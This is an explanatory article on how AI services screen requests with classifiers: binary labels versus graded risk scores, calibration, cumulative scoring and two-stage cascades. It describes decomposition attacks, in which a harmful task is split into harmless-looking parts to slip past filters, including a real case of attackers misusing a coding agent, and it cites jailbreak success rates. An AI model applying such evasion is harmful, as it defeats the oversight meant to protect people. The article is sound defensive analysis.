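# Binary and threshold-based content filters for AI, and requests split into harmless parts

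## How AI services screen requests, and what it means to split one

Companies that run chatbots, coding agents and image generators usually screen requests and answers. The large providers do this with a second, usually smaller model that checks for things the company does not allow, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, harassment, or sexual content involving children. This second model, called a *classifier*, reads a request, an answer or an image and estimates how likely or how severe a policy violation is. It becomes a *filter* once the company adds a rule that turns the estimate into an action, such as allowing or refusing the request.

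Filters work best when the harm is visible in the content the classifier checks. A user can try to hide it by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look acceptable, then combining the answers. Researchers call this decomposition, and the result is a *split request*. How much protection remains depends on where the filters are placed, what the classifiers output, and how much content each filter can check at once.

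### Where a filter can sit

The first layer of screening is the model itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests. The second is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about restoring access to a model the company had suspended, describes as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs during an interaction and block the response. A third layer reviews past use for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same three layers for its own model. The layers can fail independently, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which layer the testers attacked. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) on the model without its production classifiers, and warns that the figures cover only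 one layer.

An *input filter* reads the prompt before the model answers. Stopping a request at this point takes the least computation, but the filter has to predict from the prompt whether the answer would be harmful. An *output filter* reads what the model wrote. Microsoft applies both by default to text and images for the OpenAI models it hosts, though it checks only prompts for jailbreaks and only answers for copyrighted text. Output filters differ in timing. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a system of the same name that scores an answer token by token while the model is still producing it (a token is a word or part of one), and uses different cut-offs for questions and answers. Other services wait until the answer is complete.

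Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question, so Anthropic researchers built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an older pair of separate input and output classifiers by asking people to break both. An attack counted as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or roughly half the rate. An improvement is plausible, but two breaks are too few to give a reliable rate, and the two systems guarded different models. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computation.

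### What a classifier returns

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service whose output is typical. For each text or image, it returns an overall true-or-false flag and, for each category of harm, a true-or-false value and a number between 0 and 1 for the classifier's confidence. In OpenAI's own example, a still from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8, even though there is nothing wrong with discussing a war film. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

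Such a number is a *risk score*. Common scales run from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, and a score can measure either the probability of harm or its severity. Google's *Safety settings* compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. The filters described there act on probability alone. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which documents the company's cloud service, gives both scores. In one sample, a blocked answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for severity. Microsoft grades severity in four steps from safe to high. A 0.7 from one service may therefore measure something different from a 0.7 from another.

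The *threshold* is the score at or above which the system acts. A *binary filter* has no threshold for its operator to adjust, because its classifier gives only a safe or unsafe label under one fixed definition of harm. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *FlexGuard* that most moderation models still work this way even though platforms disagree about what to remove. X, for example, permits properly labelled adult content, while some Reddit communities do not. In practice the two designs overlap, because a yes-or-no label is often based on a score. The classifier that Wang and Li (2025) describe in *OpenGuardrails* outputs "safe" or "unsafe", but the system chooses the label by comparing the probability of the word "unsafe" with a threshold that the operator can change.

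The same score can also be used in different rules. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one classifier, Jev, in two arrangements. The simple one blocks any prompt that scores at or above a threshold. The tiered one has two cut-offs. It immediately blocks prompts above the upper cut-off and allows prompts below the lower one. For prompts in between, it waits for the model's answer and has Jev score that too. With the cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.90, only 79 of the 774 prompts that the model answered without refusing fell into the middle band, so scoring those answers added fairly little work.

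### Counting false alarms and misses

As an invented example, suppose a filter receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and blocks every request that scores 0.5 or more.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, 19 out of 950, or 2%. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so readers can conclude very little from a recall figure without its false-positive rate.

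Almost a third of the blocked requests in the table are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 2%. That share grows as misuse gets rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and both rates stayed the same, the filter would catch 4 of them and block about 20 harmless ones. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi at Oxford (2026), avoids measures that depend on how common misuse is and reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. A live service can tolerate far fewer false positives than that. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of all production traffic.

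These rates can describe single requests or whole conversations. A 1% rate per request burdens users much more than a 1% rate per conversation, because a long conversation contains many requests, and each could trigger a false alarm.

### What a split request is

Suppose a company chatbot can search an anonymised table of 400 salary records. Its policy forbids identifying anyone but permits questions about a record's office, year of joining or working hours. A user who wants to know whose salary is in record 212 asks for the office, which leaves 60 candidates, and then the year of joining, which leaves 8. The user then asks about working hours, learns that the person is part-time, and knows only one colleague who fits. None of the three answers names a person, and the user makes the identification mentally, so no filter can detect that step. A payroll clerk might ask the same three questions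 for ordinary reasons.

Pramod and colleagues define splitting more formally, as dividing a harmful goal into parts that are enough to accomplish it together, though no single part is enough alone. They also describe the parts as pieces that would individually pass a filter. This is a slightly different condition, because a part can fall well short of the goal and still look a little suspicious. Whether such a part passes depends on the filter and its threshold, and a system that records slight suspicion might be able to use that record. The harmful examples they use have three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

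For split requests, the natural measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes despite the filter. It is not simply the reverse of recall, because an attacker who gets six of seven parts past the filter may have nothing usable, or may be able to find the seventh in a library. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports an average success rate of 87% for split tasks against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no outside monitor. That figure measures attacks against an old model's trained refusals and does not carry over to current models.

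Attackers have also used this technique outside the laboratory. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent to target thirty organisations. They broke the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the overall operation only by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

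A *stateless filter* could not have done that, because it judges the current request alone. A *stateful monitor* also uses earlier messages, sessions or accounts. "Stateless" and "stateful" come from computing, where "state" is the information a program keeps from one step to the next.

### Three meanings of "accumulating risk"

*Cumulative scoring* means combining several scores into one total and comparing that total with a threshold. People use the phrase for three different things, and much of the confusion about whether it works against split requests comes from mixing them up.

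One kind of accumulation is adding up risk factors within a single request. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a filter that looks for suspicious types of phrase in each message and gives each type a weight. A claim that an administrator has already given permission counts 0.3, and an instruction to the model to switch into an unrestricted mode counts 0.5, so a message with both scores 0.8. A stateless filter can do this because the sum requires no memory of earlier messages.

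Another approach is to add up scores across the messages of one conversation. Corll's system does this too, in a second step that combines the message scores, so repeated mildly suspicious messages can together cross a threshold that no single message reaches. A monitor can also read the conversation as a whole instead of combining scores. OpenAI's system card describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the context can make it clear.

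In the widest sense, a request is split across several sessions or accounts. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from different conversations, and the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against the account involved. These measures depend on knowing which conversations belong to the same account, and an attacker can open several accounts. Brown and colleagues therefore group similar requests from different accounts, add up the highest suspicion scores in each group, and send the group to a second model for review when the total is high enough.

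A product that "accumulates risk" may do only one of these, and evidence that it works in one setting doesn't show that it works in another. If a user sends all three salary questions in one message, a filter that weighs combinations of fields within a request could catch them. If the questions arrive one at a time in the same conversation, that filter treats them as three unrelated lookups, and only a monitor that tracks the whole conversation could catch them. If they are spread across three conversations, that monitor will miss them too unless the service links the conversations through the account. If they come from three accounts, the service first has to work out that the questions belong together.

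A designer first needs to know what a risk score adds to a yes-or-no rule, since both either block a request or let it through. The designer also needs to know whether splitting a request defeats a filter that adds up scores across requests. If each part scores close to zero, the total is also close to zero, however long the filter keeps past scores, so adding them up helps only if the parts score measurably above zero. If they don't, the designer needs to know what does help and how many legitimate users, such as payroll clerks, it will block.

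## Choosing between a yes-or-no label and a graded risk score

The people who train a binary filter set one threshold for all their customers, whereas a graded risk score lets each operator choose a threshold and change it later. Operators could get much the same control from the score behind a binary label, but that score often doesn't measure what they need.

### The score behind the label

Many moderation classifiers are language models that answer with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks a token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and higher logits mean likelier tokens. Anyone who can read the logits for the two answer words can turn them into a probability. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe", the formula that both Wang and Li and Ding and colleagues use is:

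p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

The filter blocks a request if p, the probability of "unsafe", is at or above a threshold t. Suppose the logit u for "unsafe" is 1.5 and the logit s for "safe" is 2.0. "Safe" is the likelier word, so a filter that takes the model's answer lets the request through. Taking the likelier word is the same as setting t to 0.5. But p is 0.38, so a filter with t set to 0.3 would block the request. Because p depends only on the gap between the two logits, a threshold of 0.3 blocks a request even if "safe" leads by up to about 0.85.

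OpenGuardrails, Wang and Li's system, offers preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each request can set its own threshold and list of forbidden categories, so one model can serve both a bank worried about leaked data and a fiction-writing site that wants no political filtering.

Ding and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen3Guard, a widely used family of open classifiers. Wang and Li argue that the formula cannot work there because Qwen3Guard writes a structured reply ("Safety: Safe") whose first token carries no verdict, but the verdict word comes shortly afterwards and has its own logits. Lack of access to the logits is a more serious obstacle. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, could not compute a probability for one of OpenAI's smaller models because the company's interface hides them. Customers in that position can use the filter only as a binary one, even if it computes probabilities internally.

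Adjusting the threshold makes a filter stricter or more lenient, but the filter still judges each request without regard to earlier ones. If each of the three questions about salary record 212 scores 0.05, only a threshold of 0.05 or lower would stop the user, and it would also stop the payroll clerk's lookups.

### A third label

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a cruder way to adjust strictness. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. The operator treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

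The team had few examples of controversial content, so it used disagreement between classifiers to find more. It split its training data in half and trained one strict and one lenient classifier on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked an item "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed.

The effect shows up in *F1*, the usual summary measure in this field. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The invented filter in the previous section had 40 correct flags, 19 false alarms and 10 misses, so its F1 is 80/(80 + 19 + 10), or 73%.

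On ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety dataset, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Neither mode is better in general, because the people who labelled the two datasets used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The team reports an average of 90.0 for English prompts, using whichever mode scored higher on each dataset. The competing classifiers did not get this advantage.

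Wang and Li make the fair criticism that this design forces an operator to accept or reject all controversial content together, so the operator cannot be strict about violence but relaxed about politics. However, they report one F1 score per dataset for their own system and do not compare thresholds, so their results don't show how much a continuous threshold gains over two modes. Ding and colleagues' results do show this, and the gain is small for some classifiers.

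### How far to trust the number

A probability of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of requests with that score break the policy. A classifier whose scores behave this way is *well calibrated*. The standard test sorts predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. The result is the *expected calibration error*, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

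Hu ran this test on six general-purpose open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Among the five that Hu ranks, the error ranged from 0.127 to 0.368.

*Temperature scaling*, a correction that takes little compute, divides both logits by one constant fitted for each model. It cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It cannot change which of two requests scores higher or which word is more likely, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. Other thresholds need resetting. In the example above, dividing the logits by 2 raises the score from 0.38 to 0.44, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would start blocking that request.

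A well-calibrated model can still be a poor filter. OLMo-2-7B had the best calibration of the five ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst calibration and flagged 85% of the harmless items.

Classifiers built for moderation were better calibrated in Hu's comparison, but an accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, another open classifier, were among the most accurate it tested, but that their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also gave wrong answers with over 90% confidence at a substantially higher rate than the paper's own classifier. Such errors matter a great deal to an operator who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, because the reviewers will never see these confident mistakes.

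Classifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict have a worse problem, because their scores can cluster at the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such classifier's scores were at zero or one, probably because the written reasoning determines the answer before the model reaches the verdict word. With so few scores in between, adjusting the threshold has little effect. With false positives held to 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave the label without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. An operator who switches to a reasoning classifier for better judgement may therefore lose the ability to adjust the threshold usefully.

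### Adding up risk factors in one request

A score can also be a sum of weighted risk factors, as in Corll's filter. Web security has used this method for years. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, which screen the requests that browsers and other programs send to a website. According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule adds points to a total instead of blocking the request immediately: 5 if the rule's severity is "critical", 4 for "error", 3 for "warning" and 2 for "notice". After all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total is 5 or more.

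One critical match is therefore enough for the firewall to block a request. Notices add 2 points each, so two (4 points) are not enough, but three (6 points) are.

The salary chatbot could use the same numbers. Suppose its filter adds 2 points for each personal detail about one record that a user requests in a message. A message requesting only the office, the year of joining or the working hours for record 212 scores 2 and passes. A message requesting all three scores 6, and the filter blocks it. The rule catches a combination that no single factor would reveal, but it also blocks a payroll clerk who types the same message, and it cannot catch the questions if the user sends them separately. CRS has the same limit because it keeps no total beyond one request and its response.

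These totals are an unreliable measure of danger because they depend heavily on how many rules someone has written for each kind of attack. CRS has more than 50 rules for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a web form, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack that only one rule covers scores 5, though it may be just as dangerous. CRS therefore warns operators against raising the threshold above 5 for more than a short period of tuning, and criticises Cloudflare, a large web security provider, for setting its default much higher.

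Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example* shows how the action taken on a request depends on the threshold. Six rules match one request and raise its risk score to 5, 10, 15, 18, 23 and finally 26. Cloudflare challenges the request if the customer has set the threshold at 25, but takes no action if it is 40. At the CRS default threshold, the first match alone would have been enough to block the request.

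An AI filter that adds up risk factors can count the same evidence twice when two factors nearly always occur together, such as a claim of special authority and a demand to ignore the rules. Whoever sets the weights needs to check combinations of factors against real traffic, as well as each factor alone.

### Probability and severity

Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that one message contains a mild insult and 10% sure that another asks for help with a serious crime. A probability threshold of 0.5 blocks the first message and lets the second through. If the crime would do a hundred times as much harm as the insult, the second message has about eleven times the expected harm of the first. A filter that acts on severity alone might block any message that mentions a serious subject, however unlikely a violation is.

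The main commercial services handle this differently. The confidence figures in OpenAI's *Moderation* are a kind of probability. The service gives no severity score, although some narrower categories partly indicate severity, such as the subcategory of "violence" for graphic violence and the subcategory of "harassment" for threats. A film still scored 0.86 for violence but only 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service did not flag it as graphic.

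OpenAI's true-or-false flags don't follow a cut-off of 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on the company's forum, a developer shows an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. In another example, a score of 0.38 for graphic violence went unflagged, so the cut-offs probably differ by category, unless OpenAI changed the model between the two examples. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them.

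Google's cloud service returns a probability score and a severity score, and by default it blocks an answer if either reaches the chosen level. Google notes that the service's web console uses only probability. A developer who tests a setting in the console and then deploys it through the programming interface could therefore get a stricter filter than the one they tested, because the interface would block a low-probability, high-severity answer that the console allowed. For recent Gemini models, these adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on.

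In one of Google's code samples, the developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At its strictest setting, the service blocks the answer as harassment, grading both its probability (0.72) and its severity (0.31) as medium.

Microsoft has replaced a product that used yes-or-no classification with one that grades the severity of several kinds of harm, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines the grade as how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Text gets a grade from 0 to 7, and customers can ask for a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6. Images get only the shorter scale. A 6 is worse than a 2, but nothing in the definitions makes it three times as bad, so adding grades together has no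 clear meaning. Microsoft's configurable filters never block content at the lowest of four levels, "safe", whatever the customer's setting.

The difference matters for split requests because one part can be much less harmful than the finished task. Telling someone which office record 212 belongs to does almost no harm in itself, so a classifier that grades the consequences of showing that answer should give it the lowest grade. The serious harm comes from identifying the person at the end, and a score can reflect that only if the classifier also estimates the chance that the question is part of an attempt to identify someone. That chance is harder to judge from a single message.

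### Testing filters under three standards

Ding and colleagues built the *FlexBench* dataset to test whether one classifier can serve platforms with different standards. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-and-answer pairs from existing public datasets. Each item has one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The researchers define three standards. Under the strict standard, only benign content is safe. The moderate standard also permits the low tier, and the loose standard permits everything up to and including the moderate tier.

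A language model first proposed a category and a tier for each item, with reasons, and five trained annotators checked and corrected its proposals. In a second round, each annotator reviewed items that someone else had checked, and a senior annotator settled the disagreements. Starting from the model's proposals raised output from about 25 to 90 items an hour. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. People who correct proposed labels probably accept some borderline ones that they would not have chosen themselves, so the true agreement may be lower.

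Existing classifiers got their own threshold for each standard, which the researchers chose on a separate validation set. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 got written instructions for each standard instead. These are the F1 scores on prompts, with a first row worked out here for a filter that flags everything:

| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
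| LlamaGuard3 | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 |
| WildGuard | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |
| GPT-5 | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.07 | 79.90 | 73.80 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 |

Ding and colleagues describe Qwen3Guard's fall in F1 from 83.01 to 67.06 as a 19.2% drop, which is a relative figure; the difference is about 16 points. Part of the drop comes from the test itself. Half the items count as unsafe under the strict standard but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 falls when unsafe items are rarer, even if the classifier is equally good. A filter with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would score 84 under the strict standard and 76 under the loose one. Judging by that 8-point difference, the lower share of unsafe items could account for about half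 of Qwen3Guard's drop and all of FlexGuard's.

The rest of the difference is real. Qwen3Guard scores lowest on answers under the strict standard, at 69.16, compared with 81.16 under the moderate one. The share of harmful items cannot explain a drop in that direction.

Using the scores behind the classifiers' labels helped little. With its built-in modes, Qwen3Guard scores 82.55 on prompts under the strict standard and 66.74 under the loose one. Using its logits adds less than half a point under either of these standards and about four points under the standard between them. WildGuard's prompt scores were slightly worse with tuned thresholds than with its ordinary labels. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns how sure to be that content violates one policy, and even a mild message can clearly violate it.

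Some of the comparison is unfair to the older classifiers. On answers judged under the moderate standard, WildGuard scores 77.54 with its own labels but 54.55 with a tuned threshold, the same score it would get by flagging every answer. A sensible search over thresholds would have kept the better setting, so something evidently went wrong in the tuning.

### Training a score to track severity

Ding and colleagues built *FlexGuard*, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that writes out its reasoning, then a harm category and a score from 0 to 100. It writes the score as a number instead of deriving it from the probability of a verdict word, so its scores do not collapse to zero or one as those of other reasoning classifiers do.

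Training it required examples with severity scores, but the two public datasets the researchers used had only coarse labels. So they gave a larger language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, a detailed scoring guide and had it score every example. The guide divides the scale into five tiers of 20 points each. The tier sets a base score. Doubao then adds points for features such as a clear intention or a text that is mostly about the risky subject, and subtracts points for vague wording. In one published example, a violent answer gets a base of 80 plus 8, 3 and 3, for a total of 94.

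The judge's scores sometimes contradicted the original labels, so the researchers rescaled them to 0 to 40 for examples labelled safe and 40 to 100 for those labelled unsafe. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one. This raised agreement with human annotators from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on answers. As a side effect, an unsafe example with a raw score of 50 moves from the moderate tier to the high tier, because its score becomes 70.

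FlexGuard first learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and scores. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each example and training favours those that earn more reward. The model gains 1 point for a correct category and loses 1 for a wrong one. It also receives between −2 and 2 points for its score, depending on how far the score is from the target. If the target is 80, a score of 80 earns 2 points, a score of 60 earns 1 and a score of 0 loses 2.

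An operator can then use the bands in the scoring guide, setting the threshold at 20 for the strict standard, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, or tune it on a few hundred labelled examples. Tuning helped most on answers under the loose standard, where F1 rose from 77.03 to 82.38. This may be because squeezing the scores pushes some moderate content above 60.

The researchers also trained simpler versions to find out which step mattered. One version learned scores from yes-or-no labels alone. Its targets were random numbers clustered around 20 for safe examples and 80 for unsafe ones, so its output looked like a risk score but contained no information about severity. Its average F1 on prompts was 64.55, against 64.31 for a model trained to give plain labels. On answers it was worse, at 58.52 against 64.60. Training on the judge's scores, squeezed into their ranges, raised the average on prompts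 to 77.85, and the full training raised it to 81.78. Nearly all the improvement came from training the model to estimate severity rather than from replacing a label with a number.

FlexGuard's lead over other classifiers is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers used the same scoring guide to train FlexGuard and to propose labels for FlexBench, while the older classifiers had learned other definitions. On five public datasets of prompts with their original labels, FlexGuard averages an F1 of 84.2, and BingoGuard, an older classifier with severity levels, averages 84.4. On six datasets of answers, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode both average 87.6. (Ding and colleagues report 88.32 for FlexGuard, but that isn't the average of the six scores listed beside it.) A good severity score thus seems to add flexibility with little or no loss of accuracy.

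All the data are in English. Even after correction, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of prompts and a third of answers, so the difference between a score of 38 and a score of 42 probably means very little. But they ranked items by severity in much the same way, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), so a threshold that separates mild from extreme content has reasonable support.

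### When a yes-or-no rule is better

Some content is unacceptable on every platform, and an adjustable threshold is risky for such content because an operator might set it badly. Google's developer interface always blocks content that endangers children, and customers cannot change this. Google's cloud service has fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal information in answers. CRS adds up points, but it has a similar effect because one critical match is enough to meet the default threshold. This is safer than also letting factors subtract points. If vague wording lowered the score, for example, a user could get forbidden content through the filter by phrasing the request vaguely enough.

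Yes-or-no rules are also easier to explain and check. A company can tell a user which rule a message broke, and a reviewer can compare the message with the written rule. A user who is told only that a message scored 43 doesn't learn why, and an auditor reconstructing the decision later needs the threshold and classifier version in force that day. Additive systems with named factors are easier to explain and check than a single score from a language model. CRS typically logs which rule matched and the text that triggered it, so an auditor can see where every point came from.

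However, an absolute rule does not give complete protection, because the classifier enforcing it will miss some forbidden content. The rule also applies only to what it describes. For example, "Never reveal whose salary this is" matches none of the three questions about record 212, and making the rule stricter would not change that.

Many services could reasonably use both, with fixed prohibitions for a short list of harms and thresholds for everything else. They should also record the score, even when they act only on the label. If a log contains only labels, three requests that scored 0.2 look the same as three that scored 0.001, because all six are marked "safe", and a monitor could not later use the log to add up the risk over a conversation.

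## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens when it is crossed

Misuse is rare on most services, so even with an accurate filter, most flagged conversations are harmless. An operator can raise the threshold, check flagged conversations a second time, or respond in a way that inconveniences a wrongly flagged user less than a refusal would.

### Rare misuse and a second check

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At five minutes per flag, staff would need about 840 hours to review them all.

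The operator could raise the threshold, which might cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% but lower recall to 60%. Or it could keep the threshold and send the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the table below, which continues the invented example, this second classifier confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

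| Arrangement | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| First check alone, higher threshold | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| First check, then second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| First check with lower threshold, then second check | 88 | 500 | 15% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms but wrongly clears 9 harmful conversations. Reviewing the remaining flagged conversations would take 15 hours. In the last row, the first check has 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, which would be too high if every flag led to a refusal. Here it only means that the second classifier has to process about 50,000 conversations instead of 10,000. The service catches 7 more harmful conversations and raises 400 more false alarms.

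All this depends on the second classifier's 1% error rate. The operator has to measure that rate on conversations the first check flagged, because they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. A nurse's question about overdoses, for example, can trigger both classifiers for the same reason. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 20% of the first check's false alarms, 2,000 would remain.

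A second check helps less with split requests. A better classifier that reads only the question about record 212's office will probably clear it, and correctly, so the second check helps only if it also reads more, such as the earlier messages.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a set of written rules, or "constitution". According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. They also judged outputs in isolation, so they could miss an answer whose harmful meaning was clear only from the question. The system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 has two stages and reads both the question and the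 answer.

The first stage is a *linear probe*. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to work out the next token and then normally discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit for how harmful the exchange looks so far. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

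One odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the probe uses a running average of its logits. Its training also puts most weight on the tokens it scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of a harmful answer, and would stop many harmless answers that begin the same way. The weighting suits a filter that can cut off an answer midway, but it does little to teach the probe to flag a part of a split request that is harmless by itself.

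If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system escalates the conversation to the second stage, an exchange classifier that the researchers trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −2.0, the final score is −0.35, or about a 41% probability of harm. The probe's score still counts after escalation because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together missed fewer attacks than a pair of separate classifiers, even though that pair used more computation. The probe alone would be a poor basis for refusals because it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

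The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter records what it would have done without acting on it. Of every million requests, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 500 (0.05%). The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the requests it received.

Most of the saving in computation comes from the cheap first stage. An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model as its first stage, at a third of the second stage's cost, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If reading everything with the second classifier costs 1, that version costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With an almost free probe and 5.5% escalation, the cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. This agrees with the paper's own comparison:

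| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, and that its refusal rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the first published version's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' later version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clear advantage is therefore that it needs less compute.

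There is less evidence on robustness. Testers found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the cascade without a probe, and one more or one fewer success would change that comparison. No tester found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic has since reported that an automated attacker matched or beat the best human results against its biological weapons classifiers.

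For the classifier that made the final decision in the earlier cascade, the researchers decided how many false alarms they would accept and let that determine recall. They chose a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage, they chose a threshold that caught the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the extra escalations. The cascade later refused 0.036% of real traffic, about a third of the rate on WildChat, so an operator needs to check a threshold on its own users' traffic.

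### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Constitutional Classifiers++ covers a narrow range of catastrophic harms and acts during the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting broader misuse that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer from Claude, the system adds a short instruction asking the same model to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

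This takes little extra computation because the model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the start. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* that the extra computation is under 2%.

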